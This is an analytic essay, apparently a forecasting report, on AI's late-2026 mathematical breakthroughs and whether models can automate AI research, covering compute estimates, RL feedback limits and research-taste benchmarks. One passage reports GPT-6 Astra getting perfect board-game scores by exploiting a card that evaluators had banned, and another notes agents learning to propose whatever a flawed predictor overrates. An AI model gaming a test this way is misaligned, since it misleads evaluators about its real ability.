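One event that was given an 8% chance proves little by itself. Christiano calculated in advance that a gold medal would give Yudkowsky only one bit of credit, since Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high as his own. But every forecast in the table was too cautious, and the people with the best general record missed by the most. Christiano also said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He has since moved much further. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now gives a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows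 down.

Mathematicians who followed the field closely were cautious too. In September 2025, the number theorist Alex Kontorovich (2025) asked readers of *The Shape of Math To Come* to suppose, "optimistically", that AI could produce novel research within a decade, and it did so in about a year.

### From Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

Kontorovich recounts that no AI system could earn a single Olympiad point in 2023. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems came within one point of gold, and in July 2025 several systems reached it. A year later Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores (AFP, 2026, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*).

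FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, lasted little longer. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

By then the leading companies were working on problems with no known solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, because a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and was one of seven "Millennium" problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In October, OpenAI released 377 proofs at once, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* called a "deluge".

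Also in October, OpenAI published algorithms that multiply whole numbers, and compute the Fourier transform (which splits a signal into frequencies), in slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. Many experts had thought n log n was the best possible for multiplication. In November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform takes about n√(log n) operations in the standard model of such calculations, and no fewer, according to Andreas Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*

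On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, without an ordinary paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several checkers to confirm the next day that every step was valid.

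Two weeks later OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere can be matched to the ordinary sphere smoothly, without kinks in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof supplies one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

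### About two orders of magnitude

The gap between Olympiad gold and the Riemann hypothesis was 16 months, or 1.33 years. At the standard rates, training compute adds 0.7 OOMs a year and algorithmic progress another 0.5 to 1.0, so

1.33 × (0.7 + 0.5) = 1.6 OOMs, and 1.33 × (0.7 + 1.0) = 2.3 OOMs

Effective compute therefore grew by about two OOMs, or roughly 40- to 190-fold.

| Date | Result | OOMs since Olympiad gold |
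|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold | 0 |
| July 2026 | Perfect Olympiad scores | 1.2–1.7 |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | 1.4–1.9 |
| October 2026 | Faster multiplication and Fourier transform | 1.5–2.1 |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 1.6–2.3 |
| December 2026 | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | 1.7–2.3 |

The same calculation for the 37 months from Minerva's 50% on MATH to Olympiad gold gives 3.7 to 5.2 OOMs. Going from 50% on school competition problems to Olympiad gold therefore took about twice as much growth as going from Olympiad gold to the most famous open problem in mathematics, even though humans find the second step harder.

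Both ends of the 16 months are somewhat arbitrary. The Olympiad takes place once a year, and in 2024 DeepMind missed gold by a single point. Counting from the 2024 Olympiad gives 2.8 to 4.0 OOMs. The growth rate is also uncertain, because the largest training run known to outsiders is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the companies used no more training compute than before and only improved their methods, the figure falls to between 0.7 and 1.3 OOMs.

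A more basic limitation is that the sum measures how much effective compute grew while AI crossed the gap, rather than how much the crossing required. An older model might have found some of these proofs if anyone had run it on them for long enough. Companies also announce the problems they solve, not the ones they fail on. OpenAI tried its system on every open Millennium problem in September and announced a solution to one.

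### What the sum leaves out

The largest omission is inference compute. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents in its September effort and had the Navier–Stokes proof after 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 people working 2,000 hours each. It is almost 100,000 times the nine hours an Olympiad contestant gets, a difference of about five orders of magnitude. This is an upper bound, because the agents worked on several problems and the 2025 Olympiad systems may also have run many attempts in parallel. Even so, compute per problem probably grew much more than effective training compute.

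*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 300 theorems from published computer science papers. Google researchers built it from research papers because their theorems, unlike Olympiad problems, depend on specialised definitions and chains of earlier results. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30% of the theorems, the version that thinks for longer proved 52%, and an internal system that combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with a newer, cheaper model proved 71%. The newer model may account for some of the gain, but the comparison still suggests that organising several models well can more than double a score without any new training.

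A company willing to spend more per problem can therefore reach a capability earlier than the trend in training compute predicts. But spending per problem is easy to raise by several orders of magnitude only while it is small. A company that has gone from one agent to 10,000 would need 100 million agents to make the same jump again.

Unreleased models distort the calculation less. Internal models solved Navier–Stokes and the Poincaré problem, but the 2025 Olympiad golds also came from models the public couldn't use. The comparison is misleading only if companies now keep their best models private for longer than they did in 2025.

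Human guidance is harder to quantify. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), says that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge's choice of setting took research taste. One route to the Poincaré result uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison and two colleagues had defined years earlier as part of a programme for attacking such questions (Morrison, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026).

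Navier–Stokes looks like the most autonomous case, but its background is complicated. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol heavily, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it started its agents after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on his drafts, which he had been entering into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. Even without any leak, a credible rumour that a 90-year-old problem has just been solved would help a company decide where to deploy 10,000 agents.

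Formal proof checking may have mattered as much as any of these. Kontorovich gives a simple reason why long proofs should be hard for a language model. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 1,000-step proof is entirely right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If a checker catches each mistake as it happens, the model can retry that step. It then needs an average of 1/0.99 attempts per step, or about 1,010 attempts for the whole proof.

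In September 2025 Kontorovich could not state most of the theorems he cared about in Lean, because its libraries lacked the definitions. He thought the libraries would have to grow by orders of magnitude first. A year later GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours. The Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have written. Anyone can now trust an AI proof verified in Lean without reading it, provided they are satisfied with the statement it proves. The lasagna argument for the Poincaré result does not have a Lean proof yet, but the other route to that result does.

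### Patel's argument that AI research comes next

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, treats this record as a preview of what will happen in AI development. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

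He starts with how quickly models improved. He says they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve school competition problems in 2024, won Olympiad gold in 2025 and solved a Millennium problem in 2026. This makes the rise look more sudden than it was, since Minerva solved half of a set of school competition problems in 2022 and DeepMind nearly won Olympiad gold in 2024. But those were specialised systems, and general-purpose models did improve about as fast as he describes.

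Patel then replies to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that AI is beginning to automate proof but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this, but argues that because AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, a great deal must be possible without them. Mathematicians value a new theory more than an answer to a stated question, while an AI company values the answer more. It wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and it can use the change even if nobody understands why it works.

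Patel then argues that major advances in AI have come from persistently trying combinations of known ideas from neighbouring areas, which models are already good at. His example is the transformer. Researchers had already used attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper, and a friend of his who works in AI thinks people could have invented the design two years earlier. If so, thousands of tireless agents with a wide knowledge of the literature might find the next such combination quickly. Patel expects this to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

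His concession to Ord now looks slightly too generous. He wrote that progress had favoured tasks like finding counterexamples, and the Navier–Stokes and Poincaré results both fit that description. But the Riemann hypothesis was proved a week after he published, and that required showing that a statement holds without exception.

The transformer example is weaker than it looks because the right combination is obvious only in hindsight. In 2015 it was one of a very large number of possible combinations, and somebody would have had to test the others too. AI research differs most from mathematics in the resources this testing requires.

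### Checking a proof and testing a training method

A proof checker gives a definite answer cheaply and at full scale. It took a day to confirm 17 million lines, and would give the same result if run again. An idea for better training has to be tested by experiment. A test run of 10²² FLOP, about the size of a notable model's training run in 2023, takes about 7,000 chip-hours on H100s working at 40% of their peak speed. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost $14,000, so a company could try a thousand ideas for $14 million. Testing a single idea in a run the size of Grok 4's would cost 50,000 times as much as one small test, or about $700 million.

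A company would test most ideas at small scale, where results are unreliable, so an agent that tested a thousand ideas and kept those that scored best would also keep some flukes. In mathematics, a thousand wrong proofs do almost no harm because the proof checker rejects them all.

The AI researcher Cindy Wu raised a related objection, that most of the work in AI research is defining a measure that models can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist. They include a model's prediction error on text held out from its training, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that real advances in AI tend to be general, so they improve results on many measures at once. For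 example, the transformer began as a way to improve translation, and reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple code.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI research has nothing to check. Held-out error is objective and has guided pre-training for years. It is less helpful for post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened, and it doesn't show whether a model has become better at research. The relativity test would be more informative, but each run requires training a large model from scratch on a restricted library. Checks that better measure what a company wants to know tend to take more compute.

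Some parts of AI research are much closer to mathematics. For example, anyone can confirm in minutes that a program does the same training calculation in half the time. But the new Fourier transform results show that even in such cases, a proof may not be enough. For a billion data points, log₂ n is about 30, so cutting n log n to n√(log n) saves a factor of about 5.5 if all else is equal. On a real chip, though, moving data can take longer than arithmetic, and the formula leaves out constant factors that might be enormous. The Lean proof establishes how the number of operations grows, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the algorithm saves time on a chip.

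Agents in mathematics can also work in parallel. Ten thousand of them can explore separate approaches using only the compute needed to run them, whereas ten thousand agents doing AI research would also have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. If experiments limit progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model, then 10,000 agents as good at AI research as current systems are at proof would speed up the field much less than their number suggests. Choosing better experiments would help, but that takes research taste, and the record in mathematics contains little evidence about AI systems' taste because people chose almost all the famous problems long ago.

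### Solving problems as a proxy

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) presented a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they argue that companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve these problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. More than 7,000 people added their names within a week.

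According to the declaration, solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because people had to develop them to reach a solution. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the argument until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear a rush of true-or-false answers that provide no usable ideas, don't properly credit earlier work, and leave students without the problems on which they learn the craft.

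The Riemann proof is the clearest example so far. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand why. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to turn the proof into readable text passed 250,000 pages, and that he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Not all mathematicians share the medallists' view. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, explained publicly why he didn't sign. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and a community may come to interpret an AI's proofs as one did with the classification.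 This seems plausible for many results, although 250,000 pages would be hard for any community to work through.

The declaration is mainly about what is good for mathematics, and it doesn't claim that AI is incapable of insight. Its most useful point for forecasting is that famous proofs are weaker evidence of general research ability when a model produces them than when a person does. A person who proves the Riemann hypothesis has almost certainly shown great judgement about what to try. A model could prove it with less judgement if it made far more attempts and had a perfect checker.

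Patel can reply that an AI company needs results, not a textbook, and he is right about gains the company has already confirmed at full scale. But researchers also use understanding to guess which small-scale gains will survive in a large run, and without it they have to do more large runs to find out. In other sciences, finding out can take far longer. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, discussed with Patel how it can take a century to learn whether a new concept was a good one, and no company can train a model on feedback that slow.

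The record should therefore shorten some forecasts more than others. People who expected AI to need decades for hard, well-stated problems were wrong by a wide margin, and forecasts of such work should now assume gaps of a few OOMs at most. But a SAR also has to choose its experiments well on a limited budget of chips. If that took another two OOMs, it would add 14 to 20 months at the standard rates, but the mathematical record doesn't show how many OOMs it would take. The evidence is weaker still for PASTA, which would have to automate sciences where the experiments involve cells, materials or patients.

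## Whether task-specific data and feedback are the missing ingredient

Research offers far less of the quick, reliable feedback that developers use to train models in mathematics and coding. If models need such feedback to learn research, developers will have to build practice tasks for each field, and extra compute won't replace those tasks. But general training may be enough if skills learned on proofs and programs carry over to research.

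### How a checkable answer becomes a skill

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards builds on a model's successful attempts, so the model must already solve some problems some of the time. Suppose 16 of 64 attempts at a problem are correct. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, scores each correct attempt 1 and each wrong one 0, then compares each score with the average, here 0.25. A correct attempt is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. GRPO then makes every token in the correct attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely, in proportion to those differences.

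One attempt reveals little about which of its steps mattered. Over millions of attempts, though, accidental wording appears about equally often in right and wrong answers, so its effect cancels out. Useful habits, such as checking a calculation or abandoning an approach that isn't working, are more common in right answers, so the model learns them. In coding, a set of tests replaces the answer key.

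If all 64 attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Mathematics has problems at every level of difficulty, from school exercises upwards.

The training also changed how models use inference compute. Toby Ord points out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the training improved the first reasoning models even when their reasoning stayed the same length, but most of the gain came from letting them reason usefully for much longer, about 30 times longer in one example.

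Research is a poor fit for this procedure. Nobody has a million past projects with recorded outcomes for a model to practise on. A new project may take months to produce an outcome, and that outcome may be misleading, because training the same network twice from different random starting values gives different scores.

### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the task took. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

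H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is 50% and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 1,000 tokens for every minute a task would take a person. A ten-minute problem then takes 10,000 tokens, and a month-long project of 167 working hours takes about 10 million. At two operations per parameter per token, one attempt takes about 2 × 10^15 operations for the problem and 2 × 10^18 for the project.

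| Task | FLOP per attempt | Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Bits per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute problem | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 50% | 1 | 500 |
| Month-long project, reasoning only | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Month-long project, reasoning only | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Month-long project with a test run of 10²² FLOP | 10²² | 50% | 1 | 0.0001 |

Length alone cuts the information per unit of compute a thousandfold. Including one mid-sized training run as an experiment cuts it five-millionfold.

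Unreliable verdicts make this worse. If success and failure are equally likely and the grader is wrong 23% of the time, each verdict carries 1 − H(0.23), or about 0.22, bits of information.

However, the one-bit limit applies only when the sole feedback is a verdict at the end. A project with a thousand useful checks along the way could in principle yield as much information per FLOP as the short problems do, but those checks are hard to get. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which models that score intermediate reasoning give more signal than rewards based only on the outcome, but use more compute. In research, intermediate checks can also be wrong about a project's eventual value, since work that looks sensible after the first month may lead nowhere.

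The number of bits a model gets from training doesn't measure how useful the information is. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction does. But much of the information in text is about wording, and reinforcement learning has taken AI systems past human level in ways that imitation has not.

### The first millionfold increase was cheap

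Ord bases his estimate of how much compute further reinforcement learning would need on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, an American high-school contest, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take a 10,000-fold increase, twice as many orders of magnitude as with inference.

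Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundredfold more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates suggest that roughly a thousandfold more inference compute gives the same improvement, so by Ord's conversion rate, matching one step would take a millionfold more reinforcement learning compute.

Ord thinks that by October 2025 companies had already increased their compute for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they started from almost nothing. But xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, and a further millionfold increase would multiply it by about half a million. Ord puts this last multiple at a million and calculates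 that such a run would use five years of the world's electricity.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord estimated the slopes from only a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one published comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer training recipe improved more than twice as fast per order of magnitude as GRPO.

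If the slope at the frontier doubled too, a gain the size of a GPT generation would require a thousandfold increase instead of a millionfold one. Starting from Grok 4's balance, total training compute would have to grow about 500-fold, or 2.7 OOMs, which would take almost four years at 0.7 OOMs a year. If Epoch AI's objection is right, the increase would therefore be slow but not impossible, and further improvements in method would reduce the time needed.

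Ord also worried that progress would now depend on longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they use a model. Epoch AI answers that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. A score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and five million that December. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a research task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later.

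The amount of inference needed to replace a given amount of training also depends on the task. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levels off at a time horizon of around ten minutes no matter how many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 passes two hours. On tasks that the weaker model never completes, extra reasoning can't replace better training.

In October 2025 Ord suggested that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Progress over the following year counts against that, since the ECI kept rising by about 17 points a year and models proved famous conjectures. His exchange rate could still be right, because outsiders don't know how much of that progress came from more reinforcement learning compute and how much from better tasks.

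### What sets the ceiling

Ord treats his straight lines as the middle of an S-shaped curve, and studies with published data find such curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for the first large systematic study. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) gives their formula as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

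where R is the model's success rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. The model gets halfway to the ceiling at C_mid, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For example, if R₀ = 20%, A = 80% and B = 0.5, the model reaches 50% at C_mid. A hundred times that compute brings it to 75%, and a further hundredfold increase adds only about five points. Even Ord's exchange rate is therefore too optimistic near the ceiling, where a developer gains far more by raising A.

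According to the *Primer*, better data and more reliable checkers can raise the ceiling on a model's performance, whereas changes to the training procedure mostly affect how quickly the model approaches it. That favours the view that each field needs its own tasks. But pre-training also matters: *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pre-training error strongly predicts its success rate after reinforcement learning, more strongly than it predicts the success rate before. Pre-training error also predicted the ceiling for models with 20 million parameters, the only size with enough data to fit the curve. Those models are thousands of times smaller than the ones that prove theorems, so the result is suggestive at best for research.

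A developer also can't assume that the scaling curve for mathematics applies elsewhere. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Results from small runs predicted performance with up to a hundred times more compute. A player trained with ten times as much compute as another beat it on about four levels in five. In Craftax, however, the best network size didn't rise steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that such scaling laws can't hold for every environment.

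### Predicting results and grading proposals

Developers can make part of research checkable by asking a model to predict which of two ideas will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that picked the better idea 63.6% of the time. A judge with that accuracy, used as a reward, gives only about 0.05 bits per comparison. But each prediction takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to run both experiments, so it may still give more information per FLOP than running them.

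Published results can supply task-specific training examples. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards, labelled each pair with the idea that scored higher, and used them to train models with eight billion parameters. But leaderboards mostly contain ideas that someone thought worth reporting, and a researcher also has to recognise the ideas that weren't.

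*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes WMRL, a method that trains research agents on predicted experimental results, which avoids having to run each experiment during training. But an agent will learn to propose whatever the predictor overrates, so the predictor's mistakes don't cancel out as random noise does. Developers would still have to run some experiments to keep the predictor accurate.

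When no experiment can settle the matter soon enough, people can grade the work against a rubric, or list of criteria. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals from one to five. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident scores. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs with similar scores, which left 92 pairs.

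Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of those pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance, although both were among the best models at agentic work. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points, so the ranking of models means little. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that models that are good at coding will also judge proposals well. They fit METR's finding that models do poorly on its more judgement-heavy tasks.

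Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, evaluated research proposals from six models without graders. They gave the models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test can't credit a good idea that nobody pursued that year, so it measures conventional taste better than original taste.

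### Better designs, but not better questions

Political science has no equivalent of a proof checker, so it is a useful place to look for skills that carry over from fields that have one. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. In blind comparisons, AI graders and PhD candidates then judged the proposals against condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field.

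The graders preferred GPT-4's study designs only 9% of the time. From January 2026, designs from nearly all the new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI beat Snyder's published ones. Earlier models suggested crude comparisons between states with and without a policy, while the newer ones looked for natural experiments. But graders mostly considered Snyder's questions more valuable.

This is some of the best evidence for transfer, because the improvement came in a field where no program can mark the answer. It isn't conclusive, since the companies may have trained their models on social science tasks without saying so. The models also saw summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers beforehand.

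The result on questions is harder to interpret because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether there is a real standard for models to meet. Reinforcement learning would have the same problem, since a developer has nothing stable to reward if experts can't agree on which questions are good.

### Testing the choice of experiments

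*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from the AI evaluation group P-Zero Research, tested a narrower part of research taste against real outcomes. It gave models eight unpublished AI research problems, such as choosing pre-training data or protecting a model against hostile prompts. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, which was the same for every run, carried out the experiments on one H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall.

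Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each as the baseline. They measured how much less compute a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 chip-hours and the model used 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. If the recent rate carried over to frontier research, choosing experiments better would be worth an extra 1.2 orders of magnitude of experimental compute a year, more than the 0.7 orders of magnitude that training compute grows each year.

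Final scores, measured relative to the expert's, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. The two trends are compatible because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

The experts also kept some advantages. The best of them first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. When another model classified 540 of the submissions, it found none whose essential idea was absent from the literature, and it found none among the human submissions either. Most submissions from both humans and the more successful models combined known methods, so the test gives little information about who would invent a new one.

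Real research seldom comes with a scoring program, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from the models on four of the problems. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts in the baseline could see their scores. Taken at face value, hiding the score roughly halved the multipliers, which is equivalent to only three months of progress at the recent rate.

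Models have improved much more slowly at predicting exact results. Given an experiment and the scores of earlier ones in the same run, they have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best possible prediction. At the current pace, they would close 90% of it in October 2030. The gains in choosing experiments must therefore have come partly from something other than better prediction, possibly persistence. After 30 chip-hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still found an improvement, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

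When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and their caution is justified because the test supplies the problem, uses a single chip and returns a score within minutes, unlike most frontier research.

### Learning from practice

A model that learned quickly on the job would need fewer purpose-built tasks, because it could pick up an unfamiliar kind of research by doing it. In July 2026, such a model seemed far off. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), frontier models didn't improve over 30 games of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness, even though they could take notes between games and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count.

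The models were bad at limiting fatigue, the game's basic threat. Each unit of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, compared with 2.1 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score. Even a guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems remained "fairly limited by their training distributions".

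That result stood for about three months. In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and a colleague reported that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human tester had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it so that the test would measure broader skill. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

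Models could score higher because they start out better rather than because they learn from practice, so Epoch AI compared each model's score with and without eight practice games. In July, practice made no difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other frontier models achieved two or three more.

The model's parameters don't change, so this learning consists of keeping better notes, and it seems to level off early. Epoch AI stopped running a version with 18 games because the additional games had little effect. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark, thought the set-up held models back, so models may be able to learn more than their scores show.

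Other tests show fast progress too. *EdgeBench* (2026) found that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. Its 134 tasks, which include scientific discovery and formal mathematics, each last at least 12 hours and give rich feedback throughout. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, which had to work out unfamiliar games, invented a compact notation for recording their rules and its unfinished plans. None of these tests involved months of learning in a laboratory, but it is no longer reasonable to cite the July result as evidence that models can't learn from practice.

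### One field at a time, or all at once

People who expect developers to need training environments for each field can point to the ceilings in the scaling studies and the near-chance results on safety proposals. They can also point to Epoch AI's observation that much of companies' work since o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to new domains, which would make little sense if training on mathematics and code were enough. The lack of a visible speed-up on WeirdML also fits this view.

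The case for general training rests on improvements at tasks that nobody is known to have trained models for directly. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the progress on their test may be a by-product of greater general ability. Models improved at designing political science studies at about the same time as they improved at choosing AI experiments, and they improved at the board game within months. But either side can explain these cases, because the companies keep their training tasks private. A sudden gain at an obscure game might come from general skill, or from training on thousands of similar games that a company bought.

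For AI research, the dispute may matter less than it seems, because the environments are affordable. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours building each task, and a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. Building ten thousand such tasks would take about 150 person-years. Giving a model 64 attempts at each would cost about $180 million, or roughly 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

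Time is a tighter limit than money. If each run took the full 120 hours and each round of training started only after the previous one finished, a hundred rounds would take 500 days. Developers can save time by shortening the tasks, which makes them less realistic, or by overlapping the rounds, which means the model learns from outdated attempts by earlier versions of itself.

These environments would teach a model to run good small experiments on problems that someone else chose. They wouldn't show whether a problem deserved a year of the company's effort, and they could give only weak evidence about which results would hold in a full-size run. A company might still get most of the way to a SAR with them, leaving people to make a few large decisions.

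Chemistry and medicine are harder because the feedback comes from outside the computer. Ten thousand tasks with 64 attempts each would mean 640,000 laboratory projects or patient studies. Developers cannot buy those the way they buy chip-hours. In these fields, models will have to rely much more on skills that carry over from other tasks and on learning much from each experiment.

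## Controlled experiments on AI doing research

The most direct test of a model's research ability is to give it a research project and compare its result with what people achieved on the same question. In several such experiments in 2026, models usually failed at open-ended projects but did better on small problems where they could measure their own progress. Other experiments measured how much models speed up the people who use them.

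### Rediscovering a method that people had already found

InnovationEval, which Epoch AI introduced in October 2026, tests whether a model can invent something as good as a recent human invention it has never seen. The invention is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper came out too late to be in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

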